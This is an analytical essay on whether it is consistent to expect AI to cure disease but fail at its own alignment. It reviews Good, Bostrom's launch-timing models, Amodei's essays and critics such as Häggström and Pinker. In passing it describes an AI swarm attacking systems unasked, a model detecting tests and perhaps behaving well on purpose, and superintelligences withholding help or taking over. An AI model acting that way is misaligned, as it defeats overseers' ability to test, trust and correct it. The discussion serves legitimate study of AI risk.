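# Can AI Be Expected to Cure Disease but Not to Solve Its Own Alignment? Selective Optimism in Arguments About AI Risk

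## The question and how to test an argument for consistency

Many arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) combine great hope with great fear. For example, someone might claim that AI will cure most diseases within a decade and that nobody will know how to control it. A listener may reasonably ask why an AI that could cure cancer could not also work out how to make itself safe. Selective optimism means crediting future AI, within one argument, with the ability to solve some hard problems but not others of apparently similar difficulty. It is a mistake only if nothing justifies treating the problems differently.

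The specimen is only slightly cruder than what people in the field write. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. A few paragraphs later, he warns that AI's growing ability to build its own successors could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new research team at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, makes a similar pair of claims. It says that very advanced AI could help with many of the world's most important problems, and that nobody yet has a solution for steering it. Both texts use "could" where the specimen uses "will", and this difference turns out to matter.

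### The terms

An external problem is one that would exist even without AI, such as disease, poverty or climate change.

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that last case, and OpenAI focuses on it when it summarizes the problem as how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. The extreme case is superintelligence, which is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays.

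Governance of AI means the laws, institutions and agreements that decide who builds and uses AI, and under what limits. For example, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models generally. These are all rules for companies and states, whereas alignment is a property of a system. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A well-aligned system may faithfully serve a user with terrible aims, and a country with excellent AI laws may still have no one who knows how to align a superintelligence. The everyday word "control", as used in the specimen, covers both governance and alignment, as well as restraining a system whose aims are wrong.

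### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, with E for some external problem and G for alignment or governance, the specimen becomes:

1. A future AI system can solve E.
2. The same system will not solve G, its own alignment or governance.
3. Therefore the system is dangerous.

Step 1 is the ability premise and step 2 is the failure premise. Rewriting the example this way involves some interpretation. Read literally, "Nobody will know how to control it" is about human ignorance. To read it as a claim about the AI's failure, we have to assume that an AI with the answer would have shared it, and that people would have recognised it as the answer.

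The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that a system able to solve E is powerful enough to do great damage if its aims are wrong or its users are reckless. Without that premise, a system that fails to solve G might be harmless, as a pocket calculator is. Amodei reasons this way about an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worries about a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment. People who fear AI often sound impressed by it partly because many risk arguments use the ability premise twice, as the reason to expect benefits and as evidence that the system is powerful.

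### Three verdicts

An argument of this form can earn one of three verdicts.

An argument that AI will cure disease but fail to solve its own alignment contains a contradiction if its premises cannot both be true. It contains an unexplained difference if they can both be true but the person arguing gives no reason why AI should succeed at one task and fail at the other. The difference is justified if there is a reason that applies to alignment and not to curing disease. "AI systems make mistakes" is not such a reason, because they make mistakes in biology too. "A patient's recovery shows that a drug works, and nothing comparable shows that a superintelligence is aligned" is the right sort of reason, but it justifies the difference only if it is true.

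These verdicts call for different replies. A speaker who is caught in a contradiction must give up one of the claims, but the contradiction does not show which one. One person may conclude that AI will align itself after all, another that it will not cure disease. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, would find it easy to draw the second conclusion, since he considers it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Can AI cure cancer?*. Showing that a risk argument contradicts itself therefore does not show that AI is safe.

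A speaker who leaves a difference unexplained only has to say more. This complaint can be made about hopeful claims as well as fearful ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who thinks the hope needs more support than the fear, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, and does not really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### Why the bare pair is never a contradiction

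"Can do E" and "cannot do G" are claims about two different tasks. They are compatible if there is a possible situation in which both are true. Both would be true of a system that designs excellent drugs and does nothing else.

Expecting AI to cure disease but not to solve its own alignment is more surprising when the argument concerns general systems and not drug-design software, though generality does not make the two expectations contradictory. Superintelligence is defined by comparison, as outperforming the best humans. A system could be far better than any person at alignment research and still not solve the problem, just as even the best geometer cannot trisect an arbitrary angle with ruler and compass, since no such construction exists.

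A contradiction appears only when somebody adds a premise that links the two tasks. The strongest candidate is universal:

1. The system can solve any problem that humans can state.
2. Humans can state the problem of aligning the system.
3. So the system can solve the problem of aligning itself.

Anyone who accepts this universal premise and also holds that the system cannot align itself has contradicted themselves. Few people state the premise outright, but some come close. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has long described its strategy in two steps, which the Chinese technology journalist 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives in English as "solve intelligence" and then "solve everything else". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds it hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence could not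 solve "or at least help us solve". That qualification matters because a system could help with alignment without ever completing it. Hassabis's slogan also allows an exception. If solving intelligence includes making it follow human intent, alignment belongs to the first step and is not left for the finished machine.

The other line of the derivation is also open to doubt. People can ask how to make a superintelligence follow human intent, but it is less clear whether they can state the problem precisely enough for someone to recognise a solution.

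A weaker link would also suffice: a system that can solve E can solve anything no harder than E, and G is no harder than E. Most people who find the specimen odd probably have this link in mind. It assumes that problems fall on a single scale of difficulty, so that a system that can solve one problem can solve every easier one. The history of computing gives little support to that assumption. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no robot could tidy a kitchen. Without such a scale, "apparently similar difficulty" means that the problems seem similarly hard to humans, which is a reason to ask for an explanation but does not prove an inconsistency.

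### Can solve, will be used to solve, will solve in time

The universal premise also implies only that the system *can* solve G, while the failure premise is that it *will not*. Both can be true, just as a person may be able to do something and never do it.

Saying that an AI system will "solve" a problem can involve three claims. The first is that the system is able to solve it, meaning that it would produce a solution if given the right instructions and resources. The second is that people, first of all the system's owners, will choose to use it for that purpose. OpenAI made a commitment about use when it promised its new team 20% of the computing power it had secured, over four years. However able its models were, OpenAI still had to make that choice. The third claim concerns the system's own aims, which may also matter because, according to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level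 of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, including goals that give a system no reason to help.

AI will solve alignment in time only if a solution is found and put into practice before the harm it was meant to prevent. Timing matters for disease too. Amodei mentions that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived only a few years later. A late cure still saves later patients, but an alignment method that arrives after an uncontrollable system may save nobody. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, fears this outcome in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He doubts that the basic disputes about AI safety will be settled before it is too late to change course.

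Someone can therefore believe, without contradiction, that a future AI could solve its own alignment, that its owners will mostly use it for more profitable work, and that any alignment research it does will come too late. Each of these claims needs evidence. They contradict each other only if one also assumes that the owners will apply the system to alignment and that it will finish before the danger arrives, and both assumptions are forecasts, not matters of logic.

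### Four questions

The four questions below were devised for this report and are not an established method. They are meant to help readers find where the subject changes without notice between the two halves of an argument that sounds contradictory.

- Do both halves concern the same AI system?
- Do they assume the same conditions?
- Do they refer to the same date?
- Do E and G present the same kind of obstacle?

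Answering "no" to any of the first three questions usually removes the contradiction, though it sometimes makes the argument less interesting. Answering "no" to the last may justify treating the two cases differently.

The specimen doesn't make clear whether its hope and its fear are about the same system. "AI", like "medicine", covers thousands of separate things, and the "it" that nobody can control need not be the thing that cures diseases. The cures might come from fairly narrow tools and the danger from a later superintelligence. In his September essay, Amodei is hopeful about AI in general and fears a process in which each generation of AI builds the next. In his November sequel, he goes further and puts AI on both sides. He writes that the same systems, "pointed in the right direction", are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. OpenAI's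 version is more open to the charge of inconsistency because both its hope and its fear are about superintelligence.

The specimen states no conditions, so it reads as if the cures will arrive whatever happens. People who make similar arguments in real life are more careful. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) presents the benefits of AI as a sketch of a world in which everything goes right. Amodei also included a condition in a video that Anthropic made for investors in November 2026. He predicted that cancer and heart disease would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, but Constantin reported that he spoke of an age of miracles "if we do this right". His warning about loss of control concerns progress that nobody checks. The hope and the fear are therefore about different futures, and a person can take both seriously without expecting both to happen.

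However, it is inconsistent to say that AI will probably kill everyone and will probably cure cancer, unless the cures come first. Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, without claiming precision. If extinction would come before the cures, only one of the two can happen, so anyone who shares Irving's estimate can give the end of disease a probability of at most about 50%.

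The specimen is vaguest about dates, allowing a decade for the cures but giving no date for the loss of control. Counted from September 2026, Amodei's figures put the cures between 2031 and 2036, but he worries that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. On those figures, control is needed years before the cures arrive, so a system that could solve alignment in 2034 would come too late for a danger in 2027. OpenAI's pair has a different mismatch in time. Its hopeful half is about what a future superintelligence could do, while its fearful half is about what researchers did not know in July 2023. That does not rule out AI supplying the missing knowledge, and the announcement went on to propose building an AI system to do that research.

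The specimen contains nothing about obstacles, so its verdict, as worded, is an unexplained difference. OpenAI does offer a reason for the difference. Its methods for aligning AI relied on people supervising the system, and people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. If that is right, alignment faces an obstacle that grows with the same ability that makes the cures likely. Medicine may face a similar obstacle, since doctors may also have to trust results that they cannot follow. Governance faces a different obstacle, which is the need for agreement. Two of the three steps in Amodei's plan for slowing AI down depend on rival companies or rival governments agreeing, and an agreement can fail even when everyone knows what it should contain. The choice of E matters a good deal here, because governing AI looks very different from curing cancer but rather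 like dealing with climate change, which also depends on what rival states will accept.

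## The view that the benefits are conditional on control

People who predict both miracle cures and catastrophe usually defend the combination by saying that AI will cure disease if its developers align it and may kill people if they do not. The hope and the fear therefore concern different futures. Such cures are a conditional benefit, one expected only if somebody succeeds in aligning or controlling the AI. The best-known arguments that pair great benefits with unsolved control have taken this form since the 1960s, though they differ on how much of the condition people have to meet by themselves.

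### Good's proviso

In 1965, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a wartime codebreaker alongside Alan Turing, described the benefits of advanced AI as conditional on control. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is about a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

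Writers often quote the sentence without its proviso, as a Gizmodo article points out. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good believed that people needed the machine soon and needed it to be docile. He had already written in a 1959 report, which Stafforini quotes in a collection of passages on AI risk, that once machines take over all the problems of science and technology, the result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

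In his 1965 proviso, Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, which makes him an early believer in AI that helps with its own alignment. But a machine that answers such a question honestly is already under some control. Good's idea makes sense if people can secure a small amount of docility by themselves, and that is enough to obtain the rest from the machine. A machine without that docility might know the answer and withhold it, so Good's concern was the machine's willingness to help rather than its ability.

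### Bostrom's argument of 2003

Bostrom made the same pairing in 2003, in the paper on the ethics of advanced AI, and spelled out the reasoning that connects the two halves. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence would do research better than any human, so it would quickly develop the technologies that people can now foresee. With advanced nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule, it could eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction.
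2. The first superintelligence would probably be powerful enough to bring about almost any outcome, and to thwart anyone who tried to stop it.
3. Its top goal could be almost anything. Designers might give it the goal of serving humanity, or of making as many paperclips as possible.
4. It would keep the goal that it started with, because a system that wants X has no reason to turn itself into one that wants Y.
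5. The outcome therefore depends on the goal that the designers give it at the start, and they may get this wrong.

Step 1 is the premise about ability, and step 5 introduces the danger. They are consistent because step 5 doesn't reduce the ability in step 1. A superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips could presumably design cancer drugs as well as a friendly one could, but it would turn the Earth into paperclip factories instead. Its human designers make the mistake of giving it that goal before it is running.

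The designers could fail by building the machine to serve only themselves, or they could mean well but specify the goal wrongly. In a subtler failure, the machine might create a world that looks desirable today but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. Step 4 implies that success would last as long as failure, because a friendly superintelligence would not want to become unfriendly.

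Bostrom also expects the superintelligence to help work out what people want, which many people now regard as central to alignment. Someone unsure how to judge an outcome could ask it to estimate what they would have concluded after thinking about the question for a very long time, with a better memory and more intelligence. People could also ask it what they really intend by a request, so that clumsy wording would do less harm. He warns straight afterwards that this does not justify complacency about the initial goal. In his view, the machine can find out what people mean, but the designers have to make it care. This explains why great ability does not guarantee a good outcome, but it only concerns help that arrives after the designers have chosen the goal. He does not discuss whether an earlier, weaker AI could help them choose the goal well and build it in correctly.

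Bostrom adds that superintelligence could reduce other existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, such as the use of nanotechnology in war, and this changes his advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 30% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and their chance is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, their chance is 70%. Since he thinks that someone will build superintelligence sooner or later if it is feasible, Bostrom concludes that people should do it "with great care, as soon as possible". Taking care requires time, which conflicts with building it as soon as possible. More than twenty years later, he tried to calculate how much time it should take.

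### Amodei's two essays

In a 2024 essay, Amodei described the benefits of AI under five headings: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, sets out five risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called it a sequel to the first essay.

Both essays are about the same AI, and Amodei copies its definition from the first into the second. He defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

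The difference lies in the conditions. In the first essay, Amodei keeps strictly to his assumption that everything goes right. When he lists things that could slow down even a very intelligent system, he says that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people. He adds in brackets that if the AI is unaligned, "we're back to talking about risks", and does not pursue that case. He says he normally talks more about risks than benefits because he thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits unless the risks derail everything, whereas people's actions can greatly change the risks.

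In the second essay, the good future depends on several conditions, and alignment is only the first. The AI might have hostile aims. An obedient AI might help a terrorist to make a biological weapon, or help a government or company to seize power. Even a peaceful one might cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth, and very fast progress might have destabilising effects that nobody foresees. Amodei begins the chapter on terrorism by supposing that developers have solved the problem of hostile aims, and the last chapter by supposing that people have dealt with all the earlier risks and are starting to enjoy the benefits. Not all of these conditions are necessary for curing disease, since cures could arrive during mass unemployment. He ends with two possible outcomes, in which humanity either survives and builds the society described in the first essay or succumbs to "slavery and destruction".

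Amodei is less clear about what he expects AI to contribute to meeting the first condition. He proposes four defences against AI with hostile aims. Developers should improve their training methods, learn to inspect what happens inside a model (interpretability), and monitor models in use and publish the problems they find. The industry and lawmakers should also coordinate, above all through legislation. He does not list having AI do the research as a separate defence. Yet in the same essay he reports that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, and that within one or two years one generation of AI might build the next on its own. In 2024, he predicted that powerful AI would probably develop and apply interpretability better than humans can, though he was discussing its value for neuroscience. Together, these remarks suggest that AI could do much of the interpretability work he proposes.

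Amodei is more explicit about the unforeseen effects in his final chapter. He hopes that people can use AI itself to anticipate and prevent them, in a world with powerful AI "that we trust not to kill us". The AI that helps would therefore already have met the main condition.

### The conditional as a calculation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, quantifies the outcomes both if superintelligence is controlled and if it is not. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. He calculates from a person-affecting perspective, counting only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves the effect on future generations for later work.

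The simplest version is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes, the average person has about 40 years left to live, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he assumes that rejuvenation medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. A person whose yearly risk of death stays constant at *m* can expect to live 1/*m* years, so the average person would have 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years left.

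Now let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching lengthens expected life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Even a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would give an average of 140 years, compared with 40 for never launching.

The general condition allows for different death rates and for a change in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching increases quality-adjusted life expectancy if

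*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If quality of life stays the same after launch, the threshold is again 97%. Doubling it raises the threshold only to 98.6%, because the extra years already make up most of the total.

If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, so that people can expect 60 years instead of 40, the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Irving's rough estimate of a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone lies between the two thresholds. Someone who accepts that estimate would need to estimate how many years superintelligence would add before using this model to decide whether to launch.

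The result also depends on how much people care about the distant future. The 97% threshold for launching now rather than never assumes that a year of life in the thirtieth century counts as much as next year. Bostrom also considers a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes a year of life count for less the further away it is. Putting that rate into his formulas lowers the threshold to about 44%.

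In this model, the cures appear only in the branch where people survive, which has probability 1 − *x*. A person can consistently put the danger at 50% and still expect an average of 700 more years of life. But the model has only two branches, so it leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence spares people without giving them long lives, or makes their lives worse than death.

In one aside in the paper, Bostrom goes beyond the conditional defence and writes that the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be as high as 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone. That follows only if survivors would still have a good chance of receiving its medicine. Amodei, by contrast, leaves unaligned AI out of his hopeful essay altogether.

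### How long to wait

In reality people could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom supposes that the probability of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls by a constant fraction *g* every year. Its continuous rate of decline is then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), and after *t* years the risk is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. The two effects balance at

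*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. The formula gives these results for a starting risk of 50%, with no discounting and no change in the quality of life:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
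| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In the model, the best wait is short when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If risk falls by 90% a year, a short wait removes most of it. At 1% a year, waiting saves too few people to make up for those who die in the meantime, so launching immediately is best even at a 50% risk of catastrophe.

The speed of safety progress matters a great deal, and any help from AI would increase it. Risk might fall by half or more every year if AI can do alignment research well, but the first rows of the table may be closer to the truth if it can't. We can't use the formula to tell which is right, because *g* is one of its inputs.

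In a later version of the model, Bostrom does let AI speed up safety work. He divides time at the point when artificial general intelligence, or AGI, becomes available. He deliberately leaves the term loose, but it usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Before that point, safety researchers have only theory and weaker systems to work with. Afterwards, they can study the actual system in constrained conditions and may be able to use its abilities to help. Bostrom calls the burst of progress that follows a "safety windfall". He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the old pace, and finally a long period of little improvement.

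Because most of the progress comes early, the best pause in this version often lasts only months or a few years. It can even be better to hurry towards AGI to reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work to less scrupulous developers or by becoming a permanent ban.

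So Bostrom's later model, unlike the bare conditional, includes a way for AI to help meet the condition for its own benefits. However, he assumes the speeds rather than measuring them, and he does not separate the AI's contribution from what researchers learn just by having access to the real system. The windfall might therefore be large even if the AI contributed nothing, or disappointing if researchers could not trust its contributions.

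The same difficulty affects his model of safety tests, in which a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time. Bostrom starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Passing the first test would lower that average to about 20%. This large drop depends on dangerous systems failing more often than safe ones. Amodei reports that one of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could sometimes recognise that it was being tested, and he worries that a misaligned model might behave well on purpose. Developers would learn much less from such a model passing a test.

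### Who may take the gamble

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks both Bostrom's paper and Amodei's second essay. He says both men have greatly influenced him, which may partly explain the force of his criticism. He accepts the conditional claim that an aligned superintelligence would offer excellent prospects of radical life extension, but he objects to how they treat the gamble.

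Häggström objects partly to what Bostrom counts. The calculation omits future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work on the vast number of people who might live in the future helped to found longtermism, the view that the long-term future matters enormously. It also mainly measures well-being rather than what people want. Häggström suspects that the average person would not accept a 95% chance, or even a 1% chance, of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He is surely right that many people would refuse that trade, but it is harder to say how much their refusal should count, since they may never have thought seriously about living to 1,000.

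Häggström also points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to the launch of a superintelligence, though he does not require unanimity, which would amount to a ban. The comparison with surgery is weak here because a heart patient chooses the operation and bears most of the risk, whereas launching a superintelligence would put about eight billion people at risk, most of whom have not been consulted.

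Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that people should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that hurrying would make sense if only existing people mattered. Bostrom does say in the paper that his analysis by itself supports no particular policy. He has also told readers online that he would not endorse the person-affecting perspective all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex moral view, and that its implications are worth finding out. He added that governments in practice care far more about their living citizens than about people who might exist in thousands of years.

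Those readers had found another awkward consequence of the simple model. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and gave the remaining 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, slightly better than 40, and the model would favour it. Most people would call this mass murder. Bostrom replied that the model was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that a launch raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. He also thought that there might be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers matched. The first reply is fair to the simple model. But Bostrom says in the abstract that in his more elaborate models even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting",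 which is a judgement about what to do as well as about averages.

The criticism of Amodei concerns how likely people are to meet the condition. One reason for pessimism is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to seek power. Amodei regards predictions of certain doom based on this idea as too theoretical, partly because of his long experience with the messiness of real AI systems. He believes the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. Häggström replies that Amodei should explain his reasoning in detail if laboratory work has shown him why the danger is smaller. This demand is reasonable because "AI will cure disease if we align it" can be true even if we are very unlikely to align it, so the claim gives no reassurance without some account of the odds.

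### Mixing two systems

The conditional defence works only if the benefit and the risk belong to the same system. An invented example shows how large the error can be otherwise. Suppose people can choose between two AIs, and without either they can expect to live 40 more years. A modest AI would raise that to 60 years, with a 5% risk of killing everyone at launch. A strong AI would raise it to 1,400 years, with a 50% risk.

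| Benefit taken from | Risk taken from | Expected years |
|---|---|---|
| Modest AI | Modest AI | 0.95 × 60 = 57 |
| Strong AI | Strong AI | 0.50 × 1,400 = 700 |
| Strong AI | Modest AI | 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330 |
| Modest AI | Strong AI | 0.50 × 60 = 30 |

Only the first two rows describe systems that people could build. An enthusiast who combines the strong AI's cures with the modest AI's safety record gets 1,330 years, nearly twice the true figure. The opposite combination gives 30 years, which makes AI look worse than no AI. Both mistakes are easy to make in conversation because people call both systems "AI".

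Amodei and Bostrom mostly avoid this mistake by keeping to one kind of system. But with two kinds, there is another option besides launching the strong AI and never launching it, which is to build the modest AI first. If the modest AI succeeds and people can expect to live another 60 years, they have less reason to hurry. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula then gives a wait for the strong AI of about 13 years instead of 9. Bostrom writes that a medical breakthrough, especially against ageing, could push the best launch date back considerably, and that it might come from AI short of AGI. He suggests that it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. Anyone who expects fairly safe AI to cure most diseases soon therefore has a weaker case for rushing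 to build dangerous AI.

### What the "if" leaves out

The conditional defence answers the charge of contradiction, but it does not explain why alignment should be a condition for the medical benefits. A prediction that AI will cure cancer if someone else finds the cure first would not be impressive. People who expect AI to cure disease assume it can overcome the obstacles in medicine, so it is natural to ask why it would not also help to overcome the obstacles to alignment.

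Good, Bostrom and Amodei all suggest part of an answer: people can rely on an AI's help only if it is already inclined to give it. A paperclip-making AI has no reason to explain how to replace its goal. Medicine does differ from alignment in this respect, but less than it may seem, because a misaligned AI might not give honest help with medicine either. The point also applies most clearly to a powerful system with firmly hostile or indifferent aims. Good's machine only had to be docile *enough*, and an AI too weak to take over the world might still be good enough at research to help align its successor. If that works, the ability that makes the cures likely also makes the condition easier to meet. Anyone who expects the cures but doubts that people will achieve alignment still has to explain why AI would contribute so much less to alignment than to medicine.

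## The view that the risk argument contradicts itself

Some critics think the argument for AI risk contradicts itself. If they are right, the danger that makes alignment urgent is not credible, so nobody has to explain why AI would help less with alignment than with medicine.

### Brilliant and foolish at once

The best-known version of the charge comes from Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he discusses stories about an AI that follows its instructions too literally. It floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, or puts everyone on a dopamine drip because it was told to make people happy. Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting". They assume that people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine would give it control of the universe without testing it, and that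 a machine "so brilliant" that it can rewire brains would be "so imbecilic" that it causes havoc through simple misunderstandings. In his view, balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence itself, rather than extras that engineers might forget to install.

The objection is strongest when the story includes a takeover. To deceive its developers and anticipate their attempts to stop it, an AI would have to understand people very well. An AI that thought people wanted dopamine drips would presumably misread them in many other ways, and they could outwit it. So it seems that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see what people meant. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell making a similar point in a public debate. She was criticizing the example of an AI that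 is asked to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans because they cause the emissions. She called it a fallacy to think that a machine could be smarter than people in all respects and still not understand why they had made the request.

The usual reply is Bostrom's point that a machine can know what people mean without caring about it. A con artist may understand a widow's hopes better than her own children do, and use that understanding to rob her. On this view, the AI with the dopamine drips knows that its designers would be horrified, but they made the mistake of giving it a goal that the drips satisfy and that doesn't include avoiding their horror.

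Pinker supplies the premise for this reply elsewhere in the essay, where he argues against the idea that a clever machine would naturally want to dominate people and writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, a smart machine need not want what people want either. He also regards intelligence as a collection of skills, each with its own knowledge, rather than a single ability that can solve any problem. On that view, a machine could be brilliant at chemistry and very bad at understanding people, which is close to the combination he calls self-refuting.

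Pinker's point about testing still holds, but it is a forecast about human caution and does not show that the risk argument contradicts itself. In a newspaper essay, he compares the fear of AI to the fear of the Y2K bug, which was supposed to cripple computers when the year 2000 arrived. He supports his forecast with the safety record of rich societies, where deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the early twentieth century. That decline is impressive, but governments and engineers achieved it largely by studying earlier accidents. This method would be much less useful if the first serious accident killed everyone.

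*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* takes a position between the two sides. It accepts that understanding people does not make an AI care about them. But older arguments assumed that an AI might improve so suddenly that its designers would have to set its goals before it had learned anything. Today's systems learn more gradually, so developers could pause training once a model knows a good deal about human values but is not yet dangerous, and use that knowledge to set its goals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, already works a little like this. People judge a limited number of answers, and the model extends their preferences to new cases because it has already learned the relevant concepts. By the essay's own account, such plans produce only a loose alignment, which might not last as the system keeps learning.

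Anyone who replies that a superintelligence will know what we want but not care cannot also say that human values are too subtle for it to grasp. If it fails to solve alignment, there must be another reason. It may be unable to work out how to build a chosen goal into a system, which is a technical problem that knowing what humans want does not solve. Or it may be able to work that out but have no reason to tell us. The distinction between knowing and caring explains why a very capable AI might be misaligned, but it is not evidence that such an AI would be bad at alignment research.

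### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turned a related suspicion into a formal objection. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from AI roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI may well arrive, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

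They call step 1 the singularity claim. Step 2 is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named. He pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible mind at more or less every point on the graph. One such mind might be vastly more intelligent than any human and want only to count grains of sand. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions, such as a very intelligent system whose goal is to be stupid. The thesis means that great intelligence does not guarantee a good goal. Because it is only about which minds are possible, it does not imply that the first superintelligence will probably have a bad one.

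Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim, it must mean general intelligence, the broad kind humans have, at a much higher level. In the orthogonality thesis, it must mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to any given goal. If the meaning changes, the conclusion does not follow, just as "banks lend money" and "rivers have banks" do not imply that rivers lend money.

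They argue that using either meaning of "intelligence" throughout would not repair the argument. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for moral reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life. An intellect that far exceeds ours in every domain should also be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, so it is no longer clear that it could keep just any goal.

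Both premises could instead be about instrumental intelligence. Chess programs already have a superhuman amount of it, but they threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to consider facts outside the game, such as that it runs on electricity and that someone could switch it off. Müller and Cannon see this ability as a mark of general intelligence, and they ask why a system that had it would not also question its own goal.

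Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary superintelligent player of the board game Go. In the usual story, the machine can realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it seems unable to conclude that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. This limit looks arbitrary to Müller and Cannon. One could defend it by saying that no goal is really better than any other, or that the machine might see what is right without being motivated to do it. They reply that people who warn about AI rarely state or defend such assumptions. They admit that they may have made a mistake, and they still think that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very serious damage.

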